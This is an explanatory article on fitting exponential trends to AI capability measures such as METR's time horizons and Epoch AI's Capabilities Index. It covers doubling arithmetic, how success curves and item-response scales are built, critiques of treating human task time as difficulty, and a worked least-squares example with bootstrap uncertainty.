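# Fitting exponential trends to AI capability and judging single advances against them

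## What an exponential trend in AI capability is

AI capability follows an exponential trend when some measure of what AI models can do multiplies by about the same factor in each equal period of time. Researchers look for such trends by giving many models the same tests, plotting each model's score against its release date, and drawing a line through the points. They use the line to estimate the rate of progress and extend it to forecast later scores. They can also judge whether a new model's score is surprising by comparing it with the score the line predicts.

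Analysts usually fit the trend line to *frontier models*, those at or near the best measured capability at release. Many use only the *record-setting models*, each of which scored higher than every earlier model.

### The arithmetic of doubling

A quantity that gains ten minutes every month grows linearly. A quantity that gains ten per cent every month grows exponentially: the ratio between one month and the next stays constant, while the amount added keeps rising. The usual way to state the ratio is the *doubling time*, D, the time the quantity takes to double. If it starts at h₀, then after a time t it has reached

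h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/D)

with t and D in the same unit. When t equals D the exponent is 1 and the quantity has doubled; when t equals 2D it has quadrupled. To turn a doubling time into a yearly factor, set t to twelve months. A doubling time of seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3 a year. A doubling time of four months gives 2³, which is 8. After three years the seven-month trend has multiplied the starting value by about 35 and the four-month trend by 512, so a difference that looks small in months matters a great deal. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, put the pace at about one to four doublings a year in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). In yearly factors that range runs from 2 to 16.

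Each doubling adds more than all the earlier doublings combined. A quantity that starts at one minute and doubles six times reaches 64 minutes, a gain of 63. The seventh doubling adds 64. In general, n doublings from a starting value h₀ add h₀(2ⁿ − 1), and the next one adds h₀ · 2ⁿ, which is larger by h₀. On a chart with a linear scale, the latest doubling therefore always looks larger than all the growth before it, even when the doubling time has not changed.

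A *logarithmic scale* removes this effect. Equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. The line bends upward if the doubling time shortens and downward if it lengthens.

A logarithmic axis makes an exponential trend much easier to read. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's full paper (Kwa, West et al., 2025), covers models from GPT-2, which managed tasks of about two seconds in 2019, to o3, which managed tasks of about 110 minutes in 2025. On an ordinary axis ten centimetres tall, with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit 0.03 millimetres above the bottom. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, the growth from GPT-2 to o3 appears as just under twelve doublings, each taking up the same amount of space.

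An error that multiplies every model's result by the same factor shifts a straight line on this scale without changing its slope. If METR has overstated every result by a factor of ten, the corrected line is lower by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, every forecast date moves back by about 23 months, which is why METR remarks that a tenfold error shifts arrival dates by only about two years. The remark depends on the error being the same for all models. An error that grows with task difficulty would also change the slope, and the forecasts could then be wrong by much more.

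### Horizons, indices and departures from the line

In METR's work, h is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, at which METR estimates that a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR reads it off the model's *success curve*, which relates the model's chance of success to task length and does not involve dates. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results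 on the rest.

The choice of success rate affects the length of the time horizon much more than how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 days compared with every 207. The two trends are nearly parallel lines on a logarithmic chart.

The main alternative is a *capability index*, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which it computes using *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items on the same scale. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a version called the *AECI*. It adds internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the public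 index.

Indices measure capability in points. The Russian outlet iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI, compared with Epoch's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024. The periods differ, so the two figures do not show that OpenAI is moving faster than the field. A steady gain in points is linear growth, but analysts treat it as the counterpart of exponential growth because ability in item response theory plays the same role as the logarithm of the horizon in METR's formula. Equal gains in points therefore behave somewhat like equal ratios. This follows from how the statisticians built the scale, however, and a straight line in index points is weaker evidence of exponential growth than a straight line in the logarithm of something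 countable, such as hours.

AI capability could also follow a trend that isn't exponential. An *S-shaped trend* starts out nearly exponential, slows at a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. In a *hyperbolic trend*, the growth rate rises so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. All three trends look alike over a short enough period.

A new model's *departure from trend* is the gap between its score and the value that the earlier trend predicted. Analysts measure it in doublings, index points or months of progress. If the trend predicted four hours and the model reaches eight, the departure is one doubling, or seven months of progress at a seven-month doubling time. On an index that rises 14 points a year, a score five points above the trend is a little over four months ahead.

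Whether a gap of that size means anything depends on how widely models usually scatter around the trend line. Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. That interval measures uncertainty about the line itself. A new model could land above or below the line even if the line were known exactly. The *prediction interval*, the range in which one new observation should fall if the trend continues, includes both the uncertainty about the line and the scatter around it, so it is always wider than the interval for the line alone. The shaded band on METR's original chart came from resampling tasks and attempts, so it shows uncertainty about the trend, and an ordinary model could fall outside it.

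### Three meanings of "breakthrough"

People who call a model a breakthrough may mean that the trend did not predict the result, that the developer used a new method, or that the result has large consequences. A model can be a breakthrough in one of these senses but not the others.

OpenAI's o1 was the company's first "reasoning model", one that works through a problem at length before it answers. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) gives GPT-4 (March 2023) a horizon of four minutes and o1 (December 2024) a horizon of 40 minutes. At a seven-month doubling time, the horizon would double three times in those 21 months, from four minutes to 32. o1 therefore arrived about two months early, though this estimate is rough because both horizons are rounded. The new method hardly shows on the chart, and perhaps it should not, since a long steady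 trend may consist of such new methods arriving one after another.

OpenAI's o3, released four months later, extended the same approach but lay well above the long-run trend line. Kwa and colleagues report p = 0.006 for the gap, meaning that if the old trend still held, a model would land that far from the line about six times in a thousand. They took this as a hint that the trend itself had become faster in 2024 and early 2025, rather than as evidence that o3 was exceptional. To test for such a change, an analyst sets a *breakpoint*, a date at which the fitted trend may change its level or its slope. A *step* is a one-off jump followed by the old pace, and a *slope change* is a lasting change of pace. No one can tell on the day of release which of the two a model belongs to, because they differ only in the models that come afterward.

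An AI product can have large consequences without its model rising above the trend. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022 on GPT-3.5, and Lee gives that model a horizon of about 30 seconds. A trend that started at GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 and doubled every seven months would have reached almost three minutes by then. The underlying model was some months older than the product, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. ChatGPT changed the industry with a model that was, if anything, below the trend. A trend line can help decide whether a result was predictable, but it doesn't measure the importance of a method or a product.

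### From Moore's law to METR's chart

The model for all such charts comes from the semiconductor industry. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, observed that component density on chips was doubling roughly every year, and he predicted that the doubling would continue. "Moore's law" held for more than fifty years, according to an Indian Express article on METR, though not at the original rate. In 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. During the internet boom of the early 2000s, the stock analyst Mary Meeker moved markets with similar charts of online commerce, advertising and mobile phones.

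Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* traces Moore's law to Wright's law, under which the cost of a manufactured product falls at a predictable rate as production grows. The rate varies by product; wind turbines, for example, have become cheaper more slowly than transistors or solar panels. Second Thoughts expects AI to also improve more slowly at some kinds of work than others. Wright's law ties progress to production rather than time, which suggests that a steady trend over time needs steadily growing effort.

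The first well-known attempts to apply Moore's idea to AI measured the effort developers were putting in. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the computing power used to train AI systems had doubled about every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, a more than elevenfold increase each year. Capability was much harder to chart. Models kept reaching the top of each benchmark within a few years, and scores on its harder successor were not comparable, which, as Second Thoughts puts it, left nothing to draw a long-term trend line on.

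Human working time offered a common unit for measuring AI capability. Richard Ngo proposed it in 2023, defining a "one-month AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month for the same task. Joseph Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra had discussed similar ideas in 2020. METR applied the idea by measuring models on 170 tasks that take people from a second to 30 hours, and published the chart on 19 March 2025. Models from a six-year period fell close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with a doubling time of about seven months. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an interview that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line".

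Some accounts of METR's well-known plot get the details wrong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot. METR's figure in March 2025 was seven months, and the faster estimates came later. An update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, prompted the article. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for this update.

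### Who uses the charts

According to The Indian Express, investors look to METR's chart for signs that the AI boom is slowing or accelerating, and company executives have changed strategy because of it. The article also says that OpenAI and Anthropic are competing for the longest time horizon, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of continuing the trend. If so, the trend persists partly because people expect it to continue and invest accordingly.

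Forecasters use trend lines to predict when AI will reach future milestones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on time horizons and revised them in November 2026 after a report from METR, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. That report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows that outsiders can also use trends to check a single company's pace. On Anthropic's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

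The laboratories also track their own progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that the law should require developers to report signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Its own figures have been used to dispute the capability charts. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46%. That is still less than half, whereas METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, at about 12 hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real work and that the gap is widening. It is hard to dispute that the gap exists, but less certain that it is growing, since OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder work as the models improved.

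*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction, recommends time horizons as one of several warning indicators for government officials to watch. It proposes that planners decide in advance which results would make them revise their assumptions. For example, planners who had assumed that general AI would arrive slowly would have to revise that assumption if AI systems showed that they could complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

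## Choosing what to measure and on what scale

Fitting a trend to six years of AI models requires a measure on which the weakest model scores above zero and the strongest below the maximum. Hardly any single benchmark meets that condition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. On WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, o1 and o3 would probably both score close to 100%, so that test would not show progress between models either.

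### Why a single benchmark runs out

The usable range of a benchmark is narrower than 0 to 100%. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average, and mistakes in the test lower the highest attainable score. The first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43% in its three easier tiers, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, so even a flawless model could expect to score only about 57% on them. Epoch AI rescales such results so that guessing counts as zero and the highest attainable score as one.

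Even inside that range, a gain of one percentage point does not always represent the same amount of progress. As models improve, their scores on a benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 73%, 88% and 95%. Progress slows if measured in percentage points, since the yearly gain falls from 15 points to seven. But it is nearly steady if measured in the odds of a correct answer, which rise by almost the same factor each year, from 2.7 to 1, to 7.3 to 1, to 19 to 1.

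If all the questions on a test are about equally hard, the test separates models near that level very well and others not at all. Mixing easy and hard questions widens the range, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this makes the results noisy, because only a few questions sit at each level. In practice, designers aim at the current frontier. Kwa and colleagues note that the makers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam filtered their questions against the best models of the day, which biases any comparison with people.

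One benchmark's record also doesn't help to predict scores on another. Second Thoughts notes that a forecaster in 2013 could have projected speech-recognition scores to 2015, but could not have used them to predict that reading-comprehension scores would start rising quickly after 2016. METR and Epoch AI both got round this problem by putting many tests on one scale. METR's scale is based on how long humans take to do the tasks, while Epoch AI derives its scale from the test results.

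### From timed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues took most of their tasks from two existing collections: HCAST, with 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench, with seven research-engineering problems of eight hours each. They wrote another 66 tasks of one to 30 seconds so that they could measure models from before 2023. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. Longer tasks include writing a program that converts data from one format to another, which takes a person 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, which takes eight hours.

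Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then made over 800 timed attempts at the tasks, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and on the two collections of longer tasks only about half succeeded (286 of 558). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs two hours, the task's length is one hour, whereas the ordinary average would be 75 minutes.

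One of the paper's main authors wrote in a later note for METR that using ordinary averages would raise the task times by about 25%. Treating a failed five-hour attempt as evidence that the task takes more than five hours would raise them further. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their length.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure, converting graded scores with a threshold meant to represent human performance. Across models, repeated attempts at a task tend to all succeed or all fail, as in GPT-5's results, so they add less information than their number suggests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's later data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if each attempt were an independent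 draw at the fitted rate.

METR next fits a success curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fit finds h and β for each model. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance of success is σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

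For example, a model might have a horizon h of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. A 30-minute task is one doubling shorter than h, so the model's chance of success is σ(0.6), or 65%. Its chance is 35% on a two-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. At the 80% horizon, p = 0.8. Since σ(1.39) = 0.8, the task must be 1.39/0.6, or 2.3, doublings shorter than h, which gives 12 minutes. The 50% horizon is therefore five times the 80% horizon, a ratio in the middle of the range that METR reports.

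Because h and β fix the whole curve, the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. According to the METR note, a model that improves on the long tasks it usually fails can therefore end up with a shorter 80% horizon, since the fitted curve becomes flatter. METR cannot measure a 99% horizon because that would require about 300 highly varied tasks at every length and almost no scoring errors.

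METR uses release dates only to plot the finished horizon estimates. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, the straight line on the chart is therefore an empirical finding rather than something built into the method.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

The method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI models. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common measure for very different kinds of task, and treats the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real. It also lists exceptions, such as simple spatial puzzles that people solve in moments but AI models fail, and jobs that would take people an extremely long time but that models finish quickly.

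In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but think the exceptions invalidate its scale. They call the graph's vertical axis arbitrary. They argue that the time people take to count the words in a passage depends almost purely on its length, while the time they take to answer a question depends on the reasoning required, their knowledge of the subject, the tools at hand and much else. In their view, a 50% success rate cannot track all of that with any precision. They believe GPT-4 might get half the questions right in each of two reasonable collections, one averaging 30 seconds of human time and the other 20 minutes. METR's figure for GPT-4 is four minutes. They also ask where songwriting would go on the chart, given that Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah"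 on and off for half a decade.

On METR's own tasks, human time predicts success fairly well. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models. But Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study that found only a weak relationship in video understanding, and a later paper by other researchers that found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

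Marcus and Davis are right that GPT-4 has a time horizon only for a particular set of tasks, timed with a particular group of people, and Kwa and colleagues say much the same. The choice of people alone can change the result a lot. On a small set of METR's internal programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the staff's.

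The gap between 30 seconds and 20 minutes is 5.3 doublings, or about three years of progress at METR's original pace, so an error of that size would badly distort any single horizon. But an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor does not affect the slope. To show that the trend is meaningless, Marcus and Davis would have to show that the error differs between weak and strong models, and their examples do not address that.

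Nguyen and Fithian did look for such a difference. They used the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks in METR's newer collection to estimate how difficult each task was for AI, then compared that with the time it takes people. In METR's formula, difficulty must rise linearly with the logarithm of that time. The curve they fitted is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and appear the same size on METR's chart.

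Their curve predicted results on unseen tasks better than the straight line did, by all 12 measures they tried. It changed the horizons of models in the 2-to-15-minute range most, and moved some of them outside METR's 95% intervals. This is more damaging than the songwriting example because it concerns the tasks METR's chart is based on. The criticism is limited, though, because the two statisticians do not dispute the exponential growth, and they assume that an hour of human time means the same thing from one task to another, which Marcus and Davis deny.

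### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI does without human time. It works out difficulty from the results: a hard benchmark is one on which otherwise strong models do badly. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The basic formula of item response theory is

P = σ(a(θ − b))

where P is the chance that a test-taker answers an item correctly, θ is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply the item separates people above its level from people below it, and σ is the logistic function again. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. With θ = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, P is σ(1), or 73%. If a is 3 instead, P rises to 95%.

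METR's success curve has the same form, with log t as the difficulty, but its slope varies by AI model rather than by item. METR also measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks instead of inferring it from the answers.

Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the ECI, treat a whole benchmark as a single item. They replace P with the model's average score on the benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

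C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. WinoGrande has D = 0 and α = 1 by convention. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula gives them 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. A harder and steeper benchmark would separate them far better. With D = 2 and α = 4, they would score 17% and 93%.

Results from models tested on more than one benchmark put those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0, a hard one has an unknown difficulty, and both have slope 1. Model M scores 73% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 1. It scores 27% on the hard one, so that benchmark's difficulty is one unit above M's capability, at 2. An old model tested only on the easy benchmark scores 27%, so it has capability −1. A new model tested only on the hard benchmark scores 73%, so it has capability 3. The old and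 new models have no benchmark in common, but M's results let us place them on the same scale, four units apart.

Real scores don't agree this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that bring predicted scores closest to actual ones. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and left out models with three scores or fewer. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It also uses a Bayesian version of the fit that gives each score a range of uncertainty, as described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

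Benchmark results alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every predicted score unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both the zero point and the unit using the WinoGrande benchmark. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a model that scores 150 is not one and a half times as capable as one that scores 100. Epoch AI also estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so results for new models can change an old model's score.

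When an index uses only the average score on each benchmark, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves doubles the weight of its questions. Ho and colleagues accepted this because results for individual questions are often unavailable. A single capability score also hides specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini models did better than theirs predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Adding more coding benchmarks to the index will tend to raise the scores of models that are good at coding.

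### From index points to doublings

The capability of record-setting models rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, in the data of Ho and colleagues. METR's horizons rose exponentially over much the same period. The two results are compatible, because the horizon is itself roughly an exponential function of the index. Ho and colleagues fitted

h = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with h in minutes. For GPT-4 this gives just under four minutes, in line with METR's figure. For GPT-5 it gives about three hours, while METR measured two hours and 17 minutes. If C rises by r units a year, the exponent rises by 3.69r a year, and h doubles every ln 2/(3.69r) years. With r = 0.55 that is about four months. (The main text of the paper has "around 5 months", but a footnote works it out as four.)

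The choice of scale changes how much of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 appears to have been made by the time of o1-mini. In its high-effort setting, o1-mini scores 2.16 on the capability index, about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The formula converts this score into a horizon of 30 minutes, which is only about a seventh of the way from GPT-4's four minutes to GPT-5's three hours.

To test the link between the two measures, Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 60% of the models that had both scores and kept the rest for checking. They report an R² of 0.85. Individual benchmarks mostly did worse, with a median of 0.62. In *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI repeated the exercise with Anthropic's index and got an R² above 0.99 for the 50% horizon. These high correlations are weak evidence of a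 firm link, because any two quantities that both climb steadily over the years will correlate. A forecast is a better test, and the consultant's fit implied an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's chart puts it at four hours, according to Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, so the forecast was about half a doubling too high.

Instead of the formula, forecasters often use a rule of thumb that about five ECI points match one doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI gives the rule as of the index's launch and does not name a success rate. Naam gives it for the 80% horizon and credits unnamed "others". The success rate should make little difference, because the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at nearly the same pace. The formula of Ho and colleagues gives a similar figure. In it, one doubling takes an increase of ln 2/3.69, or 0.19 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.81) and GPT-5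 (2.65) are 0.84 units apart and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.19 units is about 4.5 points.

Small errors in the rule of five points per doubling of the horizon compound quickly. At Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year, the rule gives 2.8 doublings a year, which multiplies the horizon by seven. If a doubling really takes four points, the yearly factor is 11, and if it takes six, the factor is five. After a gain of 25 points, the horizon would be 32 times as long at five points per doubling, 76 times as long at four, and 18 times as long at six. METR has too few long tasks to show which figure is right for the newest models.

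### Does capability have a unit?

The same models can advance in a straight line on one axis and exponentially on another, and there is a good argument that neither axis shows capability itself. Saying that a quantity grows exponentially requires a scale on which equal intervals are equal amounts and zero means none. Length and money have such scales. For capability we have at best a ranking. Most people would agree that GPT-5 is more capable than o1, and o1 more capable than GPT-4. A ranking doesn't change under any transformation that preserves order. If we replace every ECI score with its exponential, the ranking is the same, but linear growth becomes exponential. If we take square roots instead, growth appears to slow.

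The index is also open to this argument, even though it fits the data well. Its intervals come from the logistic function, which makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark equal to a rise from 50% to 73%. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models somewhat differently. Epoch AI says that a ten-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

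Hours are no better as a unit of capability. The METR note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, and METR's figure for its successor, Opus 4.6, is about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, this one version update would be a greater advance than all the progress from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. People who follow the chart tend to count doublings instead, which makes the trend a straight line again.

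Nguyen and Fithian's item response model produces time horizons and also an ability score for each AI that isn't converted into human time. After rescaling, these scores nearly matched the points on METR's logarithmic chart, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR may have been estimating something very like an ability index all along, although it labeled the axis in hours.

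A reader commenting under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* prefers the index because it draws on more varied data. The reader argues that, if AI progress is linear, this makes the ECI much more likely than the log horizon to show it. The point about the data is fair, but progress can only be linear on a particular scale, and that scale is missing.

Defenders of the time horizon can answer that hours, unlike index points, mean something outside the test. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and a 16-hour job costs about twice as much as an eight-hour one. The METR note describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI models can replace with a 50% success rate. On this view, it hardly matters whether capability has a unit, because task length has one, and what an employer or a regulator needs to know is that the length of the tasks models can complete is growing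 exponentially.

The reply is right about task length, but it understates how hard it is to get from length to usefulness. The same METR note warns that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. Some work is worth handing over only at success rates of 98% or more, and when a more capable model fails, a person may need longer to fix the result. The note also reports that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, its benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. The type of work matters even more, with horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

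Records of real work also suggest that index scores overstate horizons. According to Naam, AI models at Google succeed 80% of the time on internal tasks of about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Index scores imply horizons 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap depends on whose time is counted, since specialists may do a task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses. Even after dividing by ten, the index-based horizons are three or four times too long for these companies' own work. To learn what a METR hour means in practice, an analyst has to compare it with a particular job.

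The choice of measure should therefore depend on the question. The horizon is the natural measure for forecasting when AI will manage month-long software projects, because that question is about length. The index has much more data for comparing models from different years across mathematics, coding and general knowledge. In either case, "exponential" describes the growth of the chosen measure.

The current relation between the two measures may not last. Kwa and colleagues note that a system able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. Its index score could still be finite. If AI reached that point by some definite date, the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially before then, even if the index kept rising by the same number of points each year. Each doubling of the horizon would then take fewer and fewer points, and the five-point rule would fail.

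## Fitting the line and computing a doubling time

The trend is a straight line fitted to the models' time horizons, plotted against their release dates. Kwa and colleagues used *ordinary least squares*, the standard method, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. For a few models, the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. Much of the disagreement about the pace of AI progress comes from earlier decisions about which models to include and where to start the line.

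### The procedure

The analyst writes down two numbers for each model. One is x, the release date in days from any convenient starting point. The other is y, the base-2 logarithm of the horizon. The least-squares line then has the slope

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages and Σ means the sum over all the models. The slope b is in doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. With natural logarithms the doubling time is ln 2/b, which comes to the same number.

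The release date is the day the developer first announced the model. OpenAI no longer offered the original versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so Kwa and colleagues measured the closest models still available and gave them the original release dates. They also tried using estimated training dates instead of release dates, one of many variations that left their results largely unchanged.

Ordinary least squares weights every model equally, although some horizons are much less certain than others. Giving more weight to the better-measured models made little difference to METR's trend.

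### An example with five models

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) published new horizons based on its newer, larger set of tasks. Five of those horizons are enough to show the method, though METR's own fit uses more models.

| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 (x) | Horizon in minutes | Base-2 logarithm (y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.907 |
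| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.919 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.741 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.322 |

The average of x is 668 days and the average of y is 6.139. GPT-4 came out 668 days before the average date, and its logarithm is 4.332 below average, so it adds 668 × 4.332, or about 2,894, to the top of the fraction. The other four models add about −10, 75, 335 and 694, bringing the total to 3,988. The bottom of the fraction is 668² + 45² + 96² + 209² + 318², or 602,270. The slope is therefore 3,988/602,270, or 0.00662 doublings a day, and the doubling time is 1/0.00662, or about 151 days.

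As a quick check, the logarithm rose by 6.51 in the 986 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, which also gives 151 days per doubling. The three models in between hardly affect the result, because GPT-4 is so far from the rest in time that the line has to pass close to it. GPT-4 alone contributes 74% of the fraction's denominator. The fitted line puts GPT-4 at 3.3 minutes, close to its measured 3.5, but puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 87 minutes, half a doubling above its measured 60.

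Dropping GPT-4 changes the averages, so the slope becomes 369.9/44,490, or 0.00831, and the doubling time falls from 151 to about 120 days. But the four remaining models cover only nine months, which is too short to estimate the slope precisely. The usual regression formula gives a 95% interval for the doubling time of 124 to 193 days with all five models and 66 to about 690 days with four, so the shorter doubling time is no evidence that progress accelerated.

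### What METR's interval includes

METR uses a *bootstrap* instead of that formula. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the whole analysis on many resampled versions of the data. Kwa and colleagues first resampled task families, which are groups of similar tasks such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. They drew families at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They then drew tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. For each resampled collection, they refitted every model's success curve, read off new horizons, fitted a new line and recorded its doubling time. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the doubling times as the interval.

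The random draws affect the horizons of single models most, making them uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction. The slope is less uncertain because the models largely share these errors. For example, a draw with unusually easy tasks raises all their horizons together.

Measuring over a long period also makes the slope less sensitive to errors in the individual measurements. METR's 95% interval for the time horizon is 1.6 to 6.9 minutes for GPT-4 and 170 to 729 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Even if the true values were at opposite ends of these intervals, the doubling time between the two models would be between 112 and 213 days. The same calculation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which are nine months apart, gives a range of 61 to 400 days.

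METR's published interval leaves out uncertainty from the choice of models, because the bootstrap resamples the tasks and attempts but uses the same models in every round. Kwa and colleagues did resample the models in a separate sensitivity analysis, where they also added random errors to the human times and varied the settings of the fit. However, they reported the effects on a forecast date and did not add them to the interval for the doubling time. In the five-model example, if we drew five models at random with replacement, GPT-4 would be missing from a third of the draws, and the doubling times from those draws would scatter far more widely.

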